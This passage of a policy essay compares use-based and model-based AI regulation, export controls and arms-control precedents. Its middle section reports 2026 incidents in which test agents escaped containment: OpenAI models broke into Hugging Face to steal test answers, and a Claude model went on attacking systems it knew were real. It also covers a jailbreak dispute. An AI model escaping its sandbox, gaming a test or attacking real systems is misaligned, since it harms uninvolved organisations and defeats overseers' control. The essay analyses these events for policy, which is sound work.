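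The new law is lighter but in one respect broader. The 2024 act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the new law covers organisations of any size, as well as nonprofits. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use such software and doesn't let individuals sue.

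California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day and are much narrower. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a business only if it has revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or makes most of its money from selling or sharing data. The software must also substantially replace human judgement. A company can stay outside the rules by having a person review each decision, if that person understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

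### When posting a job advertisement is a high-risk use

The wording of a use-based trigger can greatly affect how much it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's HB 1709. Suppose an employer advertises a job on a social network, whose software chooses which users see the advertisement and therefore who hears about the job. The bill defined decisions so broadly that merely posting the advertisement might have been a regulated use, in which case the employer would have had to write an impact assessment and a risk-management plan. A court might have rejected this reading as absurd, but the employer would have had to rely on the court to do so.

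Texas enacted HB 149 instead of HB 1709, and the law took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. It does not require private employers to write impact assessments. The law poses little risk to employers who are hiring, even if their software unintentionally rejects too many women, because unequal results alone do not prove intent under the statute.

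Colorado tried to solve the problem by exempting advertising and tools that people use only to draft or organise information for human review. It also exempted general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions about people and their terms of use forbid that use. These exclusions resolve the case of the job advertisement, but they require several pages of definitions.

### China's rules on public services

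China instead regulates generative AI according to who can use a service. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops or uses the same model without offering it to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. Much of the testing concerns content, and a technical standard calls for providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many about politically forbidden material. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

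China's rules apply to chatbots that are open to the public. This trigger is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a chatbot is public, and the regulator doesn't need to know what people will use it for. The rules reflect the Chinese government's concern with what the public reads. They would be much less useful against a dangerous agent that a company used only for its own work.

### How many firms the rules cover

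A rule on the largest models directly affects few companies, because Epoch AI's list has only 33 models and some developers made several of them. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, about 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. There are roughly 1.5 million such businesses, so about 300,000 used it. If one in 20 of those used it for a purpose listed in Annex III, the high-risk rules would cover about 15,000 deployers.

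Many more firms would have to find out whether they were covered. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, compared 106 business AI systems with the draft AI Act in 2023. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The sample was not representative, and the final text is clearer in places. But a firm that is unsure still has to pay for legal advice, even if it turns out not to be covered.

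There is little evidence on compliance costs. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of the costs to businesses. The Chamber represents the companies that would pay, but the complaint is fair, because Colorado has already rewritten its law once to reduce the burden and ought to estimate the new one.

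New York City has better data on whether firms comply. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish an independent bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and the required notices from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software has enough influence to count. California's test of whether software replaces human judgement could cause the same problem. A use-based law may change the behaviour of very few of the thousands of firms it appears to cover.

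Supporters of use-based rules can reply that these are faults of broad laws, and that a narrow rule for one sector avoids them. Illinois's ban on AI therapy places no requirements on banks or shops. American lenders already have to tell customers why they were refused credit, and Colorado will accept that federal notice in place of its own if the notice contains the same information. The EU moved in this direction in 2026, when it shifted most of the rules on AI in machinery from the AI Act to its machinery law. It also allowed the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where other product laws protect people equally well.

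Relying on sector regulators is a good approach for AI that does a familiar job in a regulated industry, where inspectors already know what a dangerous machine or an unfair loan looks like. It is less convincing for an agent that both keeps a company's accounts and rewrites its software, since no sector regulator is responsible for everything the agent does.

### What a deployer can find out

Use-based laws often make companies responsible for software they did not build. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that HB 1709 would have forced deployers to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with, and that some companies might have avoided AI as a result. In the earlier example of the bank that screens job applicants, the supplier's software sends each application to a model that runs on the developer's computers. The bank sees the application and the score, but it can't examine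 the model's weights or training data, and it may not notice when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

The scores are enough for some checks. If the software shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. American regulators treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign of discrimination. New York's audits rely on such comparisons between groups, which don't require the auditor to look inside the model. The bank can also submit the same CV under different names and compare the scores.

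Rare faults are much harder for a single deployer to find. Suppose the model badly misjudges one application in 10,000, and the bank receives 5,000 a year. The bank has about a 61% chance of seeing no such case in a year. If the supplier had 200 customers of the same size, the model would badly misjudge about 100 of their million applications a year, but the supplier would learn of these errors only if the customers noticed and reported them.

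Laws can require companies to share some of this information. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The European Union strengthened the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, but the new rules will apply only when the other high-risk duties do. A company that supplies a model for such a system will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. If somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, its original provider will have to disclose known limitations and allow access for testing. Companies that break these rules can face fines. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers to tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data and known risks.

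These duties should help the bank, which bought software made for hiring, but they do almost nothing for the shop manager with the chatbot. The EU excuses a provider from cooperating if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In Colorado, the disclosure duties cover only the uses for which the developer marketed, configured or licensed its software. Ruling out high-risk uses takes only a sentence in the terms of use, so most developers of general chatbots will presumably do it. That would leave deployers like the shop manager, who know the least about the system, with the least help.

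Developers can also share only what they know. Their list of known limitations might include a higher error rate for older applicants, because somebody has measured it, but not an aim that the model acquired during training and that nobody has detected.

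## What happens when harm comes before release?

Most of the laws described so far begin to apply when a system leaves the company that built it. The EU's duties for high-risk uses begin when a provider sells a system or puts it into service, and its duties for general-purpose models begin when the provider places the model on the market. China's rules begin when a service opens to the public. Product law has usually worked this way because a faulty kettle on a test bench endangers only the people testing it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and some of the models involved had never been released.

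### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. The company did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the attack came from models it had been testing for hacking ability. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

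OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full capabilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took them from its database.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners or customers. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, and reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI later found that the models had also entered four accounts on other online services and used two of them during the attack.

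When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often cannot detect its user's purpose.

### Anthropic's three incidents

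OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest cases date from April.

Each model was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, the machines were connected to the internet.

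| Model | What happened outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It obtained one company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | It considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
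| Internal research model | It broke into one company's online application | It concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 case the most serious. By 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to how it ran the tests than to the models' aims, but the cause matters little to a company whose database a model has entered.

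Government testers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute, which gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Some agents directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations.

### What the AI Act covers and exempts

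Whether EU law covers these incidents depends largely on Article 2 of the AI Act. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the EU, wherever the providers are based. It also covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" there, deployers located in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU.

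For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. The European Union's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. A prototype that its developer never releases may therefore fall outside the rules on general-purpose models, however much compute went into training it.

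Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a company also sells is unlikely to qualify. OpenAI's prototype is more likely to qualify, but a company that trains prototypes to improve its products is not doing purely scientific research.

Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they go on the market or into service. The work must still comply with other EU law, so the exemption is no defence against a charge of hacking or misusing personal data. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

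This exception does not settle the matter, even though the models attacked real companies. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That describes a planned field trial, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software on patients who have agreed to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, both thought they were running a contained exercise.

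A regulator could reply that a test with a working internet connection takes place in real-world conditions, whatever the company believes. This argument is stronger against Anthropic, whose test machines were connected from the start, than against OpenAI, whose models had to break out. It still strains the definition. On the more natural reading, a company has to follow the Act if it carefully plans a trial in the outside world, but may not have to if its model gets there by accident.

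The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's two models had already been released. If European customers could already use that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was no longer testing it before release. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards that no customer could use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests as taking place before deployment, which would give Anthropic a stronger claim to the exemption.

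### Does internal use count?

Developers also use unreleased models for real work, such as writing software and running experiments. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act applies to this. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act does not mention internal use explicitly, but Pistillo finds four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering it:

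- **Putting into service.** The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its coding agent to staff in Dublin would be doing this.
- **Placing on the market.** This means supplying a system for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Using it in the developer's own business could count. Commission guidelines include a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market.
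- **Being a deployer.** A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. This could include a developer's European staff, even if the system was built abroad.
- **Using the output.** If an agent in California produces research that colleagues in Paris use, the Act could apply to the company through that output.

The first reading is the most convincing, because the definition mentions a company's own use. Pistillo doubts the second, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service". All four readings also require a connection with the EU. An American developer that kept its internal agents and their output away from European staff would fall outside most of them.

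The main objection is that, for general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Pistillo replies that an internal model is most useful when a developer builds it into a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of a system the provider has put into service. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act could cover a developer's weaker, specialised systems while leaving out its most capable ones.

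This reply fits the Act's purpose, but it relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk. A company could argue that a prototype never meets the definition of a general-purpose model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk.

Another objection is that AI developers are doing scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo notes that the exemption requires research to be the sole purpose, and that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo turns to EU chemicals law, which draws a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include improving full-scale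 production. By analogy, the exemption would cover training a small model with a deliberate fault in order to study the fault, but not using an agent to improve the company's next commercial model.

The comparison with chemicals is helpful but not decisive. Scientific research has a broader meaning in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the Commission might also take a broad view and count very large-scale AI research as scientific.

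Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work done before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would end once employees start using the model for their jobs. But the summer's breaches happened during tests, so the Act might not apply to them even if Pistillo is right about internal deployment. The Commission would have a better case if a company was already using the same model in its work. OpenAI said it cut off researchers' access to its prototype after the breach, which suggests that some of them had been using it, but the company has not said what for.

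The Commission could also argue that a provider was at fault for how it tested a model that later went on sale. Once the Act covers a model, Article 55 and the Code of Practice require its provider to manage systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release. This argument is much harder to apply to a prototype that never goes on sale.

### The Commission's inquiries

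On 31 July, two days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers included questions about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, the AI Office wanted to know whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

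The European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control, model monitoring, and self-improving AI. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

That investigation was still informal in early December. Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

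Stanciuc adds that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. This argument resembles the one from Article 55 and is probably the Commission's best option for models that were already on sale or later went on sale. Both companies can still argue that Article 2(8) excludes the tests altogether. They can also dispute the timing, because the duties on models had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's known incidents happened before the Commission could enforce those duties.

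Amending the Act would be clearer than interpreting it broadly. In September, MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating to cover risks from technology still in testing. The European Union had amended the Act that summer without changing Article 2(8), but it agreed on those amendments before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

### The models that companies keep

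A gap of a few weeks between testing and release would matter less if public models were about as capable as internal ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

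Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report does not measure the gap. But there is public evidence that unreleased models are unusually capable. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's prototype took part in the Hugging Face breach.

Internal use before release dates back at least to GPT-4, which Pistillo notes was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Employees at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Under a law that starts at release, a company that held back a model because it was too dangerous would also keep it outside the law. The company could then use the model for years to write its software and train its successors, with less outside scrutiny than a weaker model on public sale would get.

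An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases would also keep models internal for longer.

### Is this a fault of use-based rules?

Supporters of rules on models can fairly cite the breaches as evidence against waiting until a system is deployed. Most use-based laws regulate products used by banks, employers or the public, and none of these was involved in the breaches.

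But rules on models can have the same gap. A model can cross the EU's compute threshold during training, months before its developer places it on the market. If the developer never plans to release the model, it can argue that the rules do not apply at all. The gap depends on when the law starts to apply, which lawmakers can choose separately from whether it regulates models or uses. SB 1047 was also compute-based, but its duties would have begun before training.

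A use-based law could cover internal work by naming it as a use, as with the coding agent discussed earlier. Lawmakers could also list testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned down. Many countries regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens in a similar way. The laboratory needs permission and suitable containment because of the work it does, whether or not it sells anything.

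For hacking tests, a rule that applies whenever someone runs a test has a clear advantage over a capability threshold, which would apply only after a test showed that the model was dangerous. In these cases, the test itself caused the harm. A law that required more testing without requiring containment would make such accidents more likely, especially because evaluators need versions of models that do not refuse dangerous tasks. A rule on testing could also cover outside evaluators such as Irregular, which would be exempt from a rule aimed only at developers.

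Internal uses are difficult to police, however. A rejected job applicant can complain about a bank's software, but a developer's internal agent has no customers, and the people it harms may not know it harmed them. Anthropic did not discover its April incidents until late July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A regulator would need developers to report their internal uses, and would first need to know which companies to ask. Training compute or spending on AI research could help identify them, so even a use-based law might need an additional trigger of this kind to cover internal uses.

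Lawmakers also had a good reason to exempt research. Without an exemption, a university group might have to complete the same paperwork for a small experiment as for a product. One possible compromise is to follow the chemicals law that Pistillo cites, which ties scientific research to controlled conditions. The AI Act could exempt tests of powerful agents only if the developer took specified steps to contain them and reported any escape.

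Some of those steps are fairly basic. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before its tests and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that had no direct internet connection, so the most capable models would need stronger containment.

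## What do arms control and export control show about item lists and end-use rules?

Long before AI, governments had to choose between controlling goods and controlling their uses, because many goods that go into weapons also have ordinary uses. A precise machine tool can cut parts for a car engine or a uranium centrifuge, and thiodiglycol, a chemical used in ink, can also be turned into mustard gas. Governments have controlled these "dual-use" goods by listing them, by asking what the buyer wants them for, or, usually, by doing both. In June 2026 the US government used a rule about buyers' purposes to restrict two AI models.

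### Listing the goods or asking about the buyer

An item list describes goods, software and technology by properties an engineer can measure. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on one list for weapons and another for dual-use goods, and each country writes the lists into its own law. Entries on the Commerce Control List, the main American list of dual-use goods, can be very exact. Many thermal cameras are exempt from the strictest controls if they capture no more than nine images a second, and manufacturers sell nine-image versions for export. An exporter can check the frame rate on the data sheet without knowing anything about the buyer.

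An end-use control covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government tells the exporter, that they are meant for a forbidden purpose or user. A seller may need no licence to export an ordinary pump to a brewery, but needs one if it knows the pump is going to a nerve-agent factory. Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations contains many of these "catch-all" rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them to restrict exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and exports to companies on its Entity List.

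Since the seller's knowledge triggers the rule, sellers have a reason not to ask questions. The US regulations therefore define knowledge to include awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. Article 4 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires an exporter who is aware of a forbidden purpose to notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The forbidden purposes are weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and use in weapons exported without permission.

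Governments can also combine the two methods in one rule. For military buyers in China, one section of Part 744 restricts only the items on a special list. For those in Russia and Belarus, it restricts everything the regulations cover, including ordinary office equipment.

### Nvidia's chips just below the line

In October 2022 BIS added advanced AI chips to the Commerce Control List. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS included the data-rate threshold because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

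Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a processing score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. These sales were legal, and so were sales of the later H800, a faster chip with a similarly reduced data rate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software that made up for much of the lost connection speed.

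In October 2023, BIS removed connection speed from the parameters, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, so that customers couldn't get the same result by buying more, smaller chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls could begin. But it had very fast memory, which helps in running large models and which the 2023 rule did not limit.

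In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, citing a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government agreed to license sales again a few months later. The A100 also first came under control through a letter, in August 2022, before BIS published its rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters often precede broader public restrictions.

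Nvidia responded to the published threshold as any company would, by selling chips that fell just below it. An AI developer might likewise keep a training run just below a compute threshold. This does little harm if a product just below the line is much less useful for the purpose the government fears. But the A800 and H800 were not much less useful, and Chinese companies could buy them freely for the year it took to fix the rule.

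### India's "peaceful" explosion

Rules about purpose can fail too. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from the reactor.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had kept its promise. The argument was less absurd then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. The suppliers had accepted the vague word "peaceful" and had few means of enforcing their own interpretation of it once the reactor was running.

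Suppliers responded by adding a list, which a committee of exporting countries that had been working on the problem since 1971 published that September. A group that also included France, which was then outside the treaty, began meeting in 1975 and published its own guidelines in 1978. This group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, calls its list a trigger list because exporting anything on it, such as a reactor or equipment for separating plutonium, triggers a requirement for international inspection. The buyer's government must also formally promise not to use the export for any nuclear explosive device, including one it describes as peaceful.

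The trigger list, which suppliers had adopted to fix a rule about purpose, also proved too narrow. During the 1980s Iraq bought a lot of dual-use equipment for a secret nuclear weapons programme. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, the suppliers added a second list for dual-use goods. In 2004 they added a catch-all rule, based on purpose, for goods on neither list.

### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

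The Chemical Weapons Convention has combined item lists with an end-use rule since it took effect in 1997. Article II defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet invented.

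The condition about types and quantities makes a purpose easier for outsiders to judge. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be testing an antidote, but if it has half a tonne in containers made to fit rockets, inspectors can infer that the agent is meant for weapons.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors routinely go:

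- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for limited purposes such as research and protection.
- Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients with some commercial uses. A plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year has to be declared.
- Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, with declarations for plants producing more than 30 tonnes a year.

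Chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it, and factories use it to make plastics, so listing it would swamp inspectors with declarations from harmless plants. But it is still a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill people, and its absence from the schedules is no defence. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 named people.

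The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted, in their case because Soviet chemists had developed them in secret and the treaty's members had never added them to a schedule. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the poison. The general purpose criterion already made the agent illegal as a weapon. In November 2019 the members agreed to add two groups of Novichoks and some related chemicals to Schedule 1, the first additions in the treaty's history, and the change took effect in June 2020.

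Two months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found traces of a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. If the law covered only listed chemicals, a weapons chemist could stay within it by altering a molecule.

But a ban on purposes is weak without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in much the same way but has no schedules and no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The chemical treaty did not prevent the attacks in Douma and Salisbury either, but its inspectors have verified the destruction of members' declared stockpiles.

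### Two AI models that were on no list

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that nearly all American export controls on AI have concerned chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would also have put the weights of the most advanced models on the Commerce Control List, if they were unpublished and the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to prepare because the firm expected enough of the rule to survive the change of president.

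In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, they promised a replacement but did not say what form it would take or when it would come. A year later, when the Commerce Department decided that two AI models were dangerous, it relied on an end-use rule instead.

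On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

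Lutnick had used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. An end-use control normally applies when the exporter knows about the forbidden purpose, but with this letter BIS informs a company that it needs a licence, whatever the company knew. The letter takes effect at once, and the government doesn't have to publish it or consult anyone first. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

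Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which is meant to keep American goods away from foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. The regulation names some of the agencies, such as Russia's GRU, and BIS refuses these licences by default. Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

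A rule about the intelligence services of a few countries now applied to nearly every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this expansion unprecedented, although the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The government's best argument for such breadth is the risk of diversion. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, gives this as Lutnick's stated reason. A Russian officer could open an account through a company in Cyprus, so a ban limited to users in Russia would be easy to get around. But the officer could just as easily use a company in Delaware, and the order left American companies free to use the models. The order also did nothing about American criminals,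 who were as able as foreign criminals to use Fable 5 to attack a hospital.

### Two accounts of the danger

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. David Sacks, who had left the administration by then, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In this account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

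Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. By the company's account, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic added that no model resists jailbreaks perfectly, so requiring every company to withdraw a product over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

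Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published neither its evidence nor its test. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology.

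Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, did the technical work. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they didn't need to.

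Lutnick had lifted the order by then. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In this second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing BIS's new evaluation of the diversion risks. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

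### Is using a model an export?

An export control can only restrict exports, and it is doubtful that anything was exported when a customer in Toronto typed a question to Fable 5. The weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The Commerce Department could have been trying to control three different things, and export law suits some of them better than others:

| Possible object of control | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
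|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well, because somebody can transfer them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the user receives only answers |

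Lutnick's order was of the broadest kind. It relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling it a "release" when someone sends a prompt and gets an answer stretches the word considerably. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, design or source code.

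Mayer Brown says that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that all three were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

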